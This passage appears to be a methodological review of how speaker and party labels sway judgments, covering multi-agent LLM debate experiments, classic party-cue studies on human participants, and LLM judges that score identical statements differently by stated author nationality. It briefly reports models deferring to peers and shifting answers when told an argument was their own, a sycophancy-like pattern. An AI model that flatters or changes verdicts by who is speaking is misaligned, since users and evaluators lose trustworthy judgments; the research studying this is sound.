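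Even so, anonymising barely changed accuracy. Choi and colleagues offer a proof that it shouldn't. They assume that the agents are copies of one model and answer from the same beliefs, so on average the answers an agent reads support each option in proportion to the belief it already holds. Adding those answers to its belief doesn't change the expected share of each option, whatever weights the agent gives them. Labels therefore affect which agents follow which, but not what the group believes on average. This proof is in some tension with the Qwen-32B result, because agents that keep more of their right answers and lose few corrections should gain some accuracy on the questions they disagree about. There may be too few such questions to change overall accuracy.

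A researcher who compared only accuracy with and without labels would have concluded the labels were harmless. Similarly, pooling verdicts can hide opposite shifts in two groups of judges.

The coefficient also varies with the debate conditions, even for the same model. It rose in the second round, when agents were responding to answers that the labels had already influenced. For Qwen-7B, it fell when the agent faced four dissenting peers instead of one.

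### Where the theory fails

Choi and colleagues predict an anonymised gap of zero on average for copies of the same model. The prediction doesn't really depend on their belief model. If the same model wrote both responses, and the prompt shows them in random order without marking which is the agent's own, the agent can't systematically favour either one.

The Llama-8B results on the medical questions contradict this. The gap was 0.151 with labels and −0.157 without them, so anonymising turned a lean toward the peer into an about equally large lean toward the agent's own answer. The belief model gives two estimates of the label's effect here. When the agents are copies of the same model, the belief terms average out both with and without labels, so the labelled gap should equal the coefficient, 0.151. Subtracting the anonymised gap from the labelled gap instead gives 0.307. For Qwen-32B, the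 two methods give similar estimates, 0.608 and 0.584.

The Llama result could be chance, or something may still have distinguished the agent's own response. It is hard to tell which because the table gives no error ranges. Mistral-7B on school mathematics is also at −0.157 after anonymising, where theory predicts zero. If chance can produce a gap that large, the nine of the 20 coefficients that are smaller than 0.157 in absolute value deserve little trust individually.

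The researchers support their model by fitting it to the debates and comparing its output with the observed rates. It reproduces the Llama gap fairly well, at −0.174. But the fit and the comparison use the same debates, and a model with adjustable weights and beliefs can match a gap that should not exist under its own theory.

### Labels that carry information

Anonymising speakers can remove useful evidence. For example, an agent may have good reason to give extra weight to a doctor's answer on a medical question.

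In an appendix, Choi and colleagues instructed their agents to act as a general assistant, a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer. On the medical questions, the coefficients were smaller than among identical agents, at 0.374 instead of 0.408 for Qwen-7B and 0.390 instead of 0.584 for Qwen-32B. Choi and colleagues also tested whether anonymising the debates reduced the doctor's influence. In disagreements, Qwen-7B agents adopted the doctor's answer 52.2% of the time with identity labels and 34.8% without them, and the assistant's answer 64.3% and 42.9% of the time. Both rates fell by about a third, and even with labels the agents followed the doctor less often than the assistant. The researchers suggest that the doctor was not a real expert, because both roles scored about 80% when answering alone.

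The reason may be simpler, because the labelled prompt printed in the paper introduces a peer only as another agent. If the experiment used that prompt, the agents never learned which peer was the doctor, and the test couldn't have shown whether they value expertise. The case counts may also be very small. The reported rates exactly match 12 and 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor, and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant. The true counts could be multiples of these, but if they are anywhere near that small, the identical drop of a third is unremarkable.

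Batra and colleagues tested the effects of status and track record separately. They introduced a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing a poor record to a strong one shifted the three models toward the peer's answer by 0.560, 0.876 and 1.905 in log-odds. Changing the status from ordinary to professor shifted them by only 0.077, 0.011 and 0.793. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The records were invented, so following them could not have made the answers more accurate. But the models did give more weight to track record, which bears on reliability, than to status, which mostly signals rank. An experiment that deletes both labels at once could not separate the effect of losing useful evidence from the effect of removing bias.

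### Labels that pull the other way

The studies disagree about whether models favor text labelled as their own or as a peer's. When Batra and colleagues marked a peer's text as the agent's own, the text gained influence in all three models. The log-odds of choosing the text's answer rose by 0.749 for Qwen3.5-9B, 1.086 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.302 for Gemma 4 E4B, so the odds roughly doubled for Qwen and nearly quadrupled for Gemma. Choi and colleagues, however, found that Llama 3.1 8B leaned toward text labelled as a peer's on all four tasks.

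Two other experiments support Batra and colleagues' findings. *Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven models an argument against their answer, presented either anonymously or as something the model itself had written in an earlier session. All seven changed their answers more often when told the argument was their own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed the same moral position to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. Models committed to it far more often when told it was their own earlier judgement, though the effect was much weaker in newer models.

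It may matter that Batra and colleagues read the model's preference straight after the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning, while the agents in Choi's experiments reasoned step by step first. An agent may start out favoring its own text and then reason its way into agreeing with its peer, but this is a guess, because neither study measured its label effect both before and after reasoning. Researchers testing political debates therefore can't borrow a correction for source labels from other work. They have to measure the effect, including its direction, with their own judges.

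### Names in more than one place

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) applies this kind of test to political text. It studies TRUST, a system that scores political statements on factual argument, on respect toward opponents and social groups, and on emotional appeal, each from −2 to +2. A fact-checking model first passes its findings to three models called advocates, one reading the statement critically, one neutrally and one charitably. If their scores differ enough, a second round begins, in which each advocate sees the other two's scores and reasons and may revise its own. A fixed rule then takes the median of their scores.

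Advocates can see the fact-checker's model name in its findings and the other advocates' model names in the second-round exchange. Dietrich called these two routes channels and asked what happens when the names are removed from the exchange alone or from both.

Dietrich measured how far each advocate's revised score moved toward the average of the other two. In one case, GPT-5.2 gave a statement about the minimum wage a 0 for factual argument, while the others gave it −1 and 0, an average of −0.5. GPT-5.2 then revised its score to −1, which counts as +1 because it moved one point in the direction of its peers. A move away from them would count as negative. Dietrich calls the average of these values an identity bias coefficient, but it differs from the quantity that Choi and colleagues defined because it uses only one arm of the experiment, either with names or without. Within one arm, an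 advocate whose first score was off by chance will tend to land closer to the others when it scores again, even if it ignores them. The counterpart to Choi's coefficient is the difference between the averages with and without names, called the name effect below.

The experiment covered 30 statements written for the purpose, on subjects from rent control to sanctuary cities, with five runs per statement in each arm. Three line-ups used one model for all the advocates and the fourth mixed the three models. When Dietrich removed names from the second-round exchange only, movement toward peers hardly changed:

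| Line-up | Names visible | Names removed from exchange | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.220 | 0.230 | −0.009 |
| Gemini | 0.407 | 0.425 | −0.018 |
| GPT | 0.644 | 0.641 | +0.003 |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.351 | +0.003 |

Removing the fact-checker's name as well produced larger differences:

| Line-up | Names visible | Names removed from both | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
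| Gemini | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| GPT | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
| Mixed | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

Dietrich concludes that the two channels have opposite effects that cancel out, so anyone who removes names from only one will wrongly conclude that identity has no effect. He adds that names increase deference among identical advocates and reduce it in the mixed line-up, and he recommends removing all names before taking any measurements.

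Cancelling effects would produce the reverse pattern, however. Suppose the fact-checker's name pushes advocates toward their peers by 0.05 and the names in the exchange push them away by 0.05. Removing only the names in the exchange would then show an effect of −0.05, because the fact-checker's name is present in both arms and drops out of the subtraction. Removing both would show zero. Dietrich found roughly zero for the partial removal and a larger effect for the full removal. Taken at face value, this means the names in the exchange had almost no effect and the fact-checker's name, which the partial removal left in place, accounted for most of the effect of full removal.

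When a debate contains several cues, their effects can still cancel out. A speaker's label might push a judge toward one side while a phrase in the speech pushes the judge away from it, so removing both could leave the verdict unchanged. Detecting this requires removing each cue alone as well as both together. Dietrich's experiment has no arm that removes only the fact-checker's name.

The effect itself is also doubtful. Dietrich acknowledges that none of the name effects reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, and asks readers to treat them as estimates of direction and rough size. Both tests include an identical arm with all names visible, so the results of those two arms should differ only by chance. For Gemini, they were 0.407 and 0.469, a difference of 0.062, which is larger than the claimed name effect of 0.037. For the mixed line-up, the identical arms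 differ by 0.037, and the claimed effect is −0.031.

A more direct comparison uses just the two anonymised arms, which differ only in whether the advocates saw the fact-checker's name. Subtracting one from the other isolates the name's effect. By this calculation, seeing the name raised movement toward peers by 0.022 for Claude and 0.075 for GPT, and lowered it by 0.007 for Gemini and 0.071 for the mixed line-up. Dietrich's calculation put the Gemini figure at +0.055. The direction he reports for identical advocates therefore holds in two of three line-ups, but the data don't establish even the signs of these effects.

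The fact-checker was always Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its name matched the advocates' only in the Gemini line-up, where the direct comparison shows almost no difference. This also weakens his suggestion that the fact-checker's name strengthens a sense of shared identity among identical advocates. The GPT line-up is the best candidate for a real effect, since its identical arms differ by only 0.009. A larger replication could settle whether that effect is real, preferably with a fact-checker model that is not also used as an advocate.

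### From participants to judges

Researchers can remove source labels without changing the argument, so the checks from the estate-tax example become trivial and they don't need a control paraphrase. If the verdict then differs, the label or its placement caused the difference, provided that the judges in both arms are alike.

Choi's subtraction also applies here. A left-leaning judge's tendency to choose side A with labels, minus the same tendency without them, has the same form as the identity bias coefficient. It also requires prior beliefs to match across the two arms, which random assignment achieves on average. With copies of one model, the expected gap after anonymising is zero because they have no reason to prefer either of two unlabelled responses, so any remaining gap is a warning that something went wrong. Left-leaning and right-leaning judges do have reasons to disagree about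 a debate without labels, and no theory predicts how large their remaining split should be.

Unlike an outside judge, the agents in these experiments also have a stake in the judgment, because one of the answers is their own. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested both participants and outside judges. An agent answered a factual question, read six other responses and answered again. Presenting the same content as the views of named people, instead of as unattributed text, lowered the quality of the agent's revised answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Outside model judges then rated the final answer twice, once alone and once with the six responses in view.

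Different judges changed their ratings in opposite directions, even though the answer was identical both times. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six responses were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. Mistral-7B also deferred least to its peers in Choi's debates, so how a model treats other speakers in a debate seems a poor guide to how it will react to them as a judge.

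None of these judges had a political identity that a label could appeal to. The labels in Choi's experiments marked authorship, not group membership. A partisan who reads "Republican debater" above a speech may regard one side as "ours" despite having written neither, and party labels may influence judgments more strongly or in a different direction than authorship labels do.

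## Party labels on the same policy

Political psychologists have studied for decades how party labels affect people's opinions of policies. They give every participant the same description of a policy, vary only which party supports it, and ask for an opinion. This is similar to deleting "Republican debater" from the top of a speech, because only the party cue changes, though participants judge a proposal instead of picking the winner of a debate. The best-known experiment found that the label mattered far more than the policy. Later ones found smaller effects or none, and psychologists still disagree about whether a label effect is a bias.

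### Cohen's welfare policies

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare and told them the study was about memory for the news. Each student read a fabricated newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and day care, and a guaranteed job when the benefits ran out after eight years. In the stringent version, the family received $250 a month and partial insurance, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. No real programme was more generous than the first or more stringent than the second.

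The report also gave the parties' positions. Either 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives and 10% of Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse. The students then rated it from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Cohen dropped seven students who had badly misremembered the report or guessed its purpose. These are the average ratings from the rest:

| Policy | Liberals, Democrats support it | Liberals, Republicans support it | Conservatives, Democrats support it | Conservatives, Republicans support it |
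|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 5.22 | 3.75 | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Stringent | 5.70 | 2.55 | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Across both policies, liberals rated a proposal 2.31 points higher when Democrats supported it, and conservatives rated it 2.80 points higher when Republicans did. The policy's content made much less difference. Across both labels, liberals rated the generous version about 0.4 points above the stringent one, and conservatives rated it about 0.3 points above. Cohen concluded that the policy's content had no persuasive effect once a party had supported it.

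The averages don't show one pattern, which Cohen hadn't predicted. When Republicans supported the proposal, both groups of students preferred the generous version by more than a point. When Democrats supported it, both preferred the stringent version by about half a point. The label therefore made roughly twice as much difference when the student's own party had taken an unexpected position. For liberals, the label made a difference of 3.15 points on the stringent policy and 1.47 on the generous one. For conservatives, the difference was 3.75 points on the generous policy and 1.86 on the stringent one.

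In a second experiment, some of the 54 liberal participants saw a policy with no party attached. They rated the generous version 4.75 and the stringent version 3.31, a difference of 1.44 points. Other participants read that Republicans supported the generous policy or that Democrats supported the stringent one, and the preference reversed, to 3.20 for the generous policy and 5.00 for the stringent one. Cohen interprets this as participants giving the content no weight. But the labels lowered the generous policy's rating by 1.55 points and raised the stringent policy's by 1.69, so the ratings would look the same if participants had given the content its full weight and added the effect of the labels. The first experiment is better evidence that labels interfere with content, because it paired each policy with both labels.

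A third experiment, with conservatives who saw both policies side by side, produced the same reversal. Participants who saw the labels said they had read the report just as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details, so skimming doesn't explain the effect.

The samples were small, with about nine students per cell in the first experiment. The reports also differed in more than the party label. When Democrats supported the policy, the report quoted one of them saying it would "lighten the financial burden of the poor", and when they opposed it, a Democrat called it a band-aid. Cohen therefore tested the label without the quotations on 29 more liberals, who read the generous policy either alone or with only the information that Democrats opposed it. The opposition lowered their ratings from 5.20 to 4.07. This 1.13-point difference is smaller than the 1.55 points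 in the second experiment, so the quotations may have contributed to the effect, but the groups are too small to tell.

### What participants thought had moved them

Cohen also asked the students to rate, again from 1 to 7, how much various factors had contributed to their opinions. In the first experiment, the average ratings were 5.71 for the details of the proposal, 5.88 for their own philosophy of government, and 3.25 for the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican. In the second, students who had read about the parties' positions rated the parties' influence at 3.46, which was not significantly higher than the 2.91 given by students who hadn't.

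Participants saw more of this influence in others than in themselves. In a fourth experiment, liberals rated the effect of party lawmakers on their own opinion at 3.43, on the average Democrat at their school at 5.24, and on the average Republican at 5.61. A researcher therefore can't find out by asking a judge whether the phrase "death tax" affected the judgment.

The fourth experiment also suggests why the students were so sure that the details had persuaded them. The 49 participants read about a federal programme that guaranteed job training and work to people on welfare, then wrote an editorial for or against it, which they believed a campus policy institute would use. Without a label, 76% wrote in favour. When the report added that Democrats opposed the programme and Republicans supported it, 71% wrote against. The two groups also described the programme differently. Coders who didn't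 know which report a student had read found that 16% of the editorials in the unlabelled group mostly described a stringent programme, compared with 54% in the labelled group. The unlabelled group wrote of helping poor people "find employment and support themselves", while many in the labelled group expected the programme to "dump beneficiaries into menial labor".

The students may have been right that the policy's details mattered to them. But they were reacting partly to details the report left open, which they filled in after learning which party opposed the policy.

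### More information about the policy

If people use a party label to fill in missing details about a policy, the label should matter less when fewer details are missing. Bullock (2011) tested this in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, with two experiments that gave people substantial information about a policy alongside the parties' positions. Participants' attitudes responded at least as much to the information as to the party cues, and the cues didn't seem to make them think less about the policy. Bullock limits his conclusion to people who have such information, and he thinks citizens rarely do.

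According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people with clear information about a policy relied less on party cues. Encouraging people to think harder about politics did not measurably reduce the parties' influence, which fits Cohen's finding that participants who saw party labels were already reading carefully.

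Bullock's findings are still hard to reconcile with those of Cohen, whose students were shown the monthly payments and time limits. Cohen selected people with strong views on welfare, which probably made the party's position more important to them. But party cues also influence people outside his laboratory sample. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* cites Hill and Huber (2019), who found that people who learn how each party voted in Congress shift their own positions toward their party's representatives.

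A debate judge considers arguments as well as information. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, tested what happens when an argument and a cue conflict. They used 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

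The experiment could have come out in two ways. In an invented example, support for a policy starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The message alone raises it by 5 points, and the leader's opposition alone lowers it by 8.

| Invented figures | No message | Message | Effect of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader cue | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Leader opposed, effects add | 42 | 47 | +5 |
| Leader opposed, cue interferes | 42 | 43 | +1 |

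If the effects of the leader's position and the argument add, the leader's position lowers support but the argument persuades as much as before. If they interfere, people who know the leader's position largely ignore the argument. Tappin and colleagues found that the effects add. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the messages did, but there was no evidence that the positions made the messages less persuasive. The pattern held across issues, demographic groups and different kinds of cue. In Rand's summary, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, partisans treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence.

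*A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reproduced the main results, which held up under several further checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it does not replace a test on a new sample. The original study could also have missed slight interference, because a difference between two effects is harder to estimate than either effect alone. The leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply, whereas Cohen's reports quoted politicians from both parties. Interference might appear when the cue comes with its own arguments.

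If party labels weaken the effect of arguments, removing them from a debate transcript should make judges more responsive to the better argument. If labels and arguments instead have separate effects that add together, removing the labels takes away a bias toward one side but leaves judges about as sensitive to argument quality as they were. The partisan split would shrink in both cases, so researchers would also have to vary the strength of the arguments to tell them apart.

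### Statements with and without a party

*A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2026) came closest to testing source labels as they are ordinarily used. The researchers wrote 68 short statements of political opinion: 30 liberal, 30 conservative and 8 centrist. Each participant read 30 statements chosen at random and rated how liberal or conservative each one was and how much they agreed with it. One group read the statements alone, and the other read them after an opening such as "A Democrat says". The main sample was 508 people, representative of the United States by age, gender, race and party. An earlier sample included 296 online workers, students and volunteers.

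The label made almost no difference. The only significant difference in the main sample was that strong Republicans disagreed more with liberal statements when they knew a Democrat was speaking (p = 0.03). With five groups of respondents, three kinds of statement and two questions, there were 30 comparisons, so chance alone would produce one or two such results. The earlier sample didn't show the effect, and several of its differences went the other way. The researchers caution that a larger sample might detect effects that theirs missed.

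A likely explanation is that people could already infer the party from the statements, so a label such as "A Democrat says" added little information. On average, liberals and conservatives placed the statements at the same points on the scale, with or without a label. Individual ratings varied quite widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points on the 100-point scale, but most people could tell a liberal statement from a conservative one.

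The labels also always matched the statements, so they never surprised anyone, whereas Cohen's labels had their largest effects when they were surprising. *Is it the Message or the Messenger* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) found something similar with speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Participants heard either the president or an actor deliver the same content. The president's identity affected beliefs, beyond the effect of the words, only when he took an unexpected position and the listener belonged to his party.

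Familiarity with the policy probably matters too. Cohen expected group influence to be limited on issues such as abortion, where people already know what the policy is and what it stands for. The statements in the spectrograph were opinions that people might meet online, but Cohen made up his welfare proposals, so hardly anyone had heard of them. If familiarity does matter, a label should have little effect in a debate about the minimum wage but could have a large effect in one about an obscure procurement bill.

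The outcome measured may also explain part of the difference. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When information came from a source in the respondent's own party rather than the other party, support for the policy rose by 0.37 points on a ten-point scale among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats. Trust in the messenger rose by 1.03 and 1.26 points, about three times as much. A debate judge decides which speaker argued better, which is partly a judgment of the speaker, so a label might sway debate verdicts more than it sways agreement with a statement.

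### When the label is evidence

A party's position can be evidence about a policy, which is the main objection to calling every label effect a bias when the policy is the same under both labels. Lawmakers have usually read more of a bill than a newspaper report contains, so their support or opposition can be a clue to what the rest is like. People can also infer something from a label about a speaker's competence or honesty, or about the policy's likely consequences, since the party that sponsors a programme may also end up running it.

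Consider a liberal reader of Cohen's job-training report, with invented numbers. Before she learns the parties' positions, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the programme has a serious catch, such as forcing people into bad jobs. She expects Democratic lawmakers to oppose 80% of programmes with such a catch and 10% of those without. When she reads that they oppose this one, Bayes' rule gives

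> probability of a catch = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 67%

If being certain of a catch would lower her rating by 3 points, the rise in its probability from 20% to 67% lowers it by 1.4. In Cohen's experiment, the rating dropped by 1.30, from 4.97 to 3.67. A reader with no party loyalty who merely trusts some lawmakers' judgment could therefore react as strongly as Cohen's students did, though the example's numbers are invented and prove nothing about those students.

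This objection also explains why surprising labels have larger effects. Readers expect Democrats to support a generous welfare policy, but a Democrat's support for a stringent one suggests that it has some merit the report didn't mention. The objection fits Tappin and colleagues' results as well, because a person who treats a leader's position as one more piece of evidence has no reason to discount the arguments.

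Cohen's participants, however, don't seem to have been consciously deferring to better-informed lawmakers. If they had relied on the party's expertise, they could have said so, but they rated the party's influence on their views as low and credited the policy's details. Students who knew more about welfare should have needed the label less, but Cohen found that they followed it as much as those who knew less. That comparison involved only 54 people, who rated their own knowledge.

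Once Cohen accounted for how liberal the students thought the programme was, what thoughts they had listed about it and which values they stressed, the label had no remaining effect. This would be expected if the label had changed their beliefs about the programme and those beliefs had changed their opinions of it. But the result would be the same if the students first sided with their party and then imagined a programme that justified doing so. Cohen varied only the label, so his statistical analysis couldn't establish which came first.

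### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) stated the general condition in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. An experiment that changes one feature of a description isolates that feature's effect only if the change leaves people's beliefs about every other feature the same. In their standard example, calling a foreign country a democracy also changes where people think it is, so the effect of the word "democracy" includes the effects of location and any other beliefs the word changes, as well as the effect of the political system.

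For a party label, the condition can be written as a sum:

> label effect = identity effect + effects of changed beliefs about the policy, the speaker and the consequences

The experiment measures the left side, which equals the first term on the right only if the label doesn't change those other beliefs. The label did change them in Cohen's fourth experiment, where it tripled the share of editorials describing a stringent programme.

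Researchers can check for this with what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test. They ask participants about background features that the label couldn't have caused, such as how much the job programme pays, and compare the answers across versions. If the answers differ, the label also conveyed other information. Similar answers are evidence against this only for the features the researchers asked about.

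They also compared three ways of preventing the problem. The easiest, telling participants to imagine that everything else is the same, doesn't work. People seem unable to keep a belief fixed when asked to, much as thinking harder didn't free McKay's participants from their party's influence.

A better way is to give everyone the missing background. A report on the job programme could state the wages, the types of job and the penalties for refusing one. Participants would then have no reason to infer those details from the parties' positions, and any remaining label effect would have another cause. Dafoe and colleagues found that this method equalises beliefs about the details supplied and others closely correlated with them, but not about other details, and nobody can list everything a party's support might imply. A long briefing also changes what the experiment measures, because most voters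 never get one.

The third way is to have the scenario assign the party label by chance. Suppose that a Democrat and a Republican drafted a bill together and drew lots to decide whose name would go on it. The name then gives no clue to the bill's content, so if people still like the bill better under their own party's name, the effect is much closer to pure identity. This method can keep participants' beliefs about the bill's other features the same without a briefing, but they have to understand and believe the story. The lottery is also unusual enough to draw attention to the label, and a sponsor chosen by lot may arouse less loyalty than a real one.

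A party label gives the judge less information in an AI debate. A system assigned to argue for repealing the estate tax hasn't read a bill that the judge hasn't, and the label "Republican debater" is no evidence of its competence. Its opponent also has a strong incentive to point out any catch in the policy, so the judge depends less on the label to learn of it. The judge can still use labels to fill gaps when both speeches are vague about what the policy would do. Adding the same short factual briefing, such as the tax's threshold and rates, to the original and stripped transcripts would fill the most obvious gaps.

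### Judges who guess the missing label

Judges still guess a speaker's party from the speech after the label is deleted, as readers of the estate-tax debate could. Judging a transcript with and without labels therefore compares a judge who knows the speaker's party with one who has a good idea of it.

This can make the verdict gap much smaller than the effect of identity. Suppose that a judge of the stripped speech is 85% sure that the speaker for repeal represents the Republicans. Someone with no idea would be at 50%, and someone who sees the label is at 100%. If the effect on the verdict grows in proportion to the judge's confidence, then removing the label removes only

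> (100 − 85) ÷ (100 − 50) = 30%

of it. An identity effect of ten points would appear as a verdict gap of three. Cohen's first experiment avoided this dilution by comparing two opposite labels instead of a label with none, so each participant had a definite belief about the policy's supporters. Researchers could do the same by swapping the labels on two AI debaters. But a "Democratic debater" who argues for repealing the estate tax is surprising, and surprising labels are the ones most likely to be taken as evidence about the argument.

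Judges may also guess differently depending on their own politics. In the spectrograph study, the statement people found hardest to place was sympathetic to the Soviet Union, and each side attributed it to the other. If left-leaning and right-leaning judges both attribute an unlabelled speech to their opponents, both may mark it down, so a vague speech could score lower without a label than with an accurate one.

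After the verdict, researchers can ask each judge which party the speakers seemed to represent, how sure the judge is, and what the proposed policy would do. Asking earlier would encourage judges to think about party while they were still deciding.

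## Source names on the same text

Unlike Cohen's students, a model judge can rate the same text under several names without remembering its earlier ratings, so researchers can measure how each name changed a text's rating. Recent experiments have varied a statement's author, the countries in a legal analysis, and the user who asks for an opinion.

### One statement, ten conditions

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) first had four models write the texts: OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2, and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model gave its view of "the right position to hold" on 24 topics, from vaccination mandates to the war in Ukraine, in 50 one-paragraph statements per topic.

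All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. One condition gave no author. The other nine attributed the statement to a person, to a person from the United States, France or China, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings, each with a short explanation.

When no author was named, the average rating was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Spitale concluded that there is "no LLM war of ideologies". But the judges were rating positions that they or similar models had recommended, so their high ratings don't predict how they would score two opposed speeches. They disagreed most about Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek gave its own statements 91.7% on average and Grok's 56.3%. The high ratings also leave little room for a name to raise a score, so the design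 is better at detecting when a name lowers a score than when it raises one.

The name that hurt most was "a person from China". It lowered DeepSeek's ratings by 6.18 percentage points across all topics, and every judge's ratings on the three topics in international politics:

| Judge | Change in rating with a Chinese author, international politics |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 points |
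| Grok 2 | −14.22 points |
| Mistral | −4.51 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.64 points |

Mistral's drop is larger than o3-mini's, but only o3-mini's is significant. The researchers' usual test compares the ranks of the ratings, not their averages, so a few ratings that fell to near zero could have lowered Mistral's average without changing most ranks.

DeepSeek's drop also varied widely by topic. International politics, one of eight equal groups of topics, accounts for about 3 of the 6.18 points. On the environment, attributing statements to a Chinese author made no visible difference to the ratings. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek rated statements 1.17 points higher when they were attributed to a Chinese author and 1.47 points lower when they were attributed to an American one.

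### The 75 percent figure

The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news summary of the study, gives a more dramatic number. It reports that on topics like Taiwan, DeepSeek reduced its agreement "by up to 75 percent" when the author was Chinese, but doesn't specify the baseline for that percentage. The study measures the effect of a name as the average rating with the name minus the average rating without an author, which is a difference in points on the rating scale, not a share of the original rating.

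The average drop on Taiwan can be worked out from the preprint. The three topics in international politics have 200 statements each, and DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24.43 points across the three and by 23.19 on Ukraine, but rose by 1.17 on Gaza. The drop on Taiwan must then be

> 3 × 24.43 − 23.19 + 1.17 ≈ 51 points

When no author was named, DeepSeek's average rating on Taiwan was about 79%, so a drop of 51 points is about 65% of that rating. Neither figure matches the 75 in the summary, but the summary says "up to", so 75 may describe the worst-affected set of statements.

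Scores for individual statements fell further. DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". In another example that Germani and Spitale discuss, the score for a statement about media freedom fell from 95% to 20%.

### What the judges were rating

DeepSeek's explanations suggest why the scores collapsed. In the Taiwan example, it objected that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 similarly gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal didn't match the American system.

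In both cases the judge seems to have rated whether the position suited the author instead of whether it was right. Germani and Spitale argue that the models infer the view a person from that country would hold and then evaluate the text from that perspective. They also consider that developers may have trained the models to give politically cautious answers on sensitive topics. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The prompt may have contributed, since the researchers asked for agreement with a text "written by" someone without explaining why they gave the author's nationality.

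These drops are hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence. A Chinese citizen who supports Taiwanese independence is contradicting the government and takes a risk by saying so, which is, if anything, a reason to take the statement more seriously. Similarly, Obama and Trump were more persuasive to Americans in their own party when they took an unexpected position.

The mismatch matters for political debates because researchers may want to swap the labels on two debaters. If a model judge reads "Democratic debater" above a speech for repealing the estate tax, it may mark the speech down for being out of character. After a swap, both speeches would have mismatched labels, so the penalties might cancel, but only if they were equal. A judge asked to pick the better argument may also be less prone to this error than one asked to rate agreement, but nobody seems to have tested this on the same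 texts.

Attributing a statement to a language model made little difference. It lowered Mistral's ratings by 0.85 points, DeepSeek's by 0.53 and Grok's by 0.34, and raised o3-mini's by 0.6. The University of Zurich quotes Spitale describing a "built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is a strong phrase for effects below one point. The results for named models are harder to interpret because the prompt also stated each model's country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China". When Grok rated texts on international politics lower under DeepSeek's name, it could have been reacting to the model or the country.

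All four models date from late 2024 or January 2025, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current models.

### Hiding the countries from the judge

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, removed names from longer texts and checked how much the judge could still work out. They were testing whether language models analyse the same act differently depending on which country commits it. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building in a town called Eastville and kill 106 civilians from Ukraine. In the paired scenario, Ukrainian forces do the same to civilians from Russia. Seven models analysed 5,600 such pairs in total.

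A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then read both answers in a pair, scored how unequally they treated the two countries from 0 to 15, and named the country that came out better. The judge could see the countries' names, so its scores might have reflected its own leanings. To test this, the researchers masked 1,050 pairs and had Claude and a second judge, GLM-4.7, score them again.

To mask the countries, the researchers replaced "Russia" with "Country X" and "Ukraine" with "Country Y". They also replaced the words for each country's people, capital, leaders and characteristic places, and redacted terms specific to that pair of countries. They kept legal instruments and regional organisations that both countries share, because these belong to the legal analysis and don't reveal which country is which.

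The masked and original scores agreed closely, at 0.97 for Claude and 0.95 for GLM-4.7 on a measure where 1 means identical scores. The judges also rescored 350 unmasked pairs to show how much their scores vary without masking, and agreement was 0.99 for Claude and 0.98 for GLM-4.7.

Masking country names lowered the scores Claude gave by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension. Some of that drop could come from the odd wording of "Country X", so the researchers also masked pairs of invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, about which Claude can have no real-world view. Masking lowered those scores by 0.05. The difference is the effect of knowing the real countries, which was 0.20 points for Claude and 0.13 for GLM-4.7. The seven models' average scores for real countries in conflict or tension ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, so the judge's knowledge accounts for only a small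 part of them.

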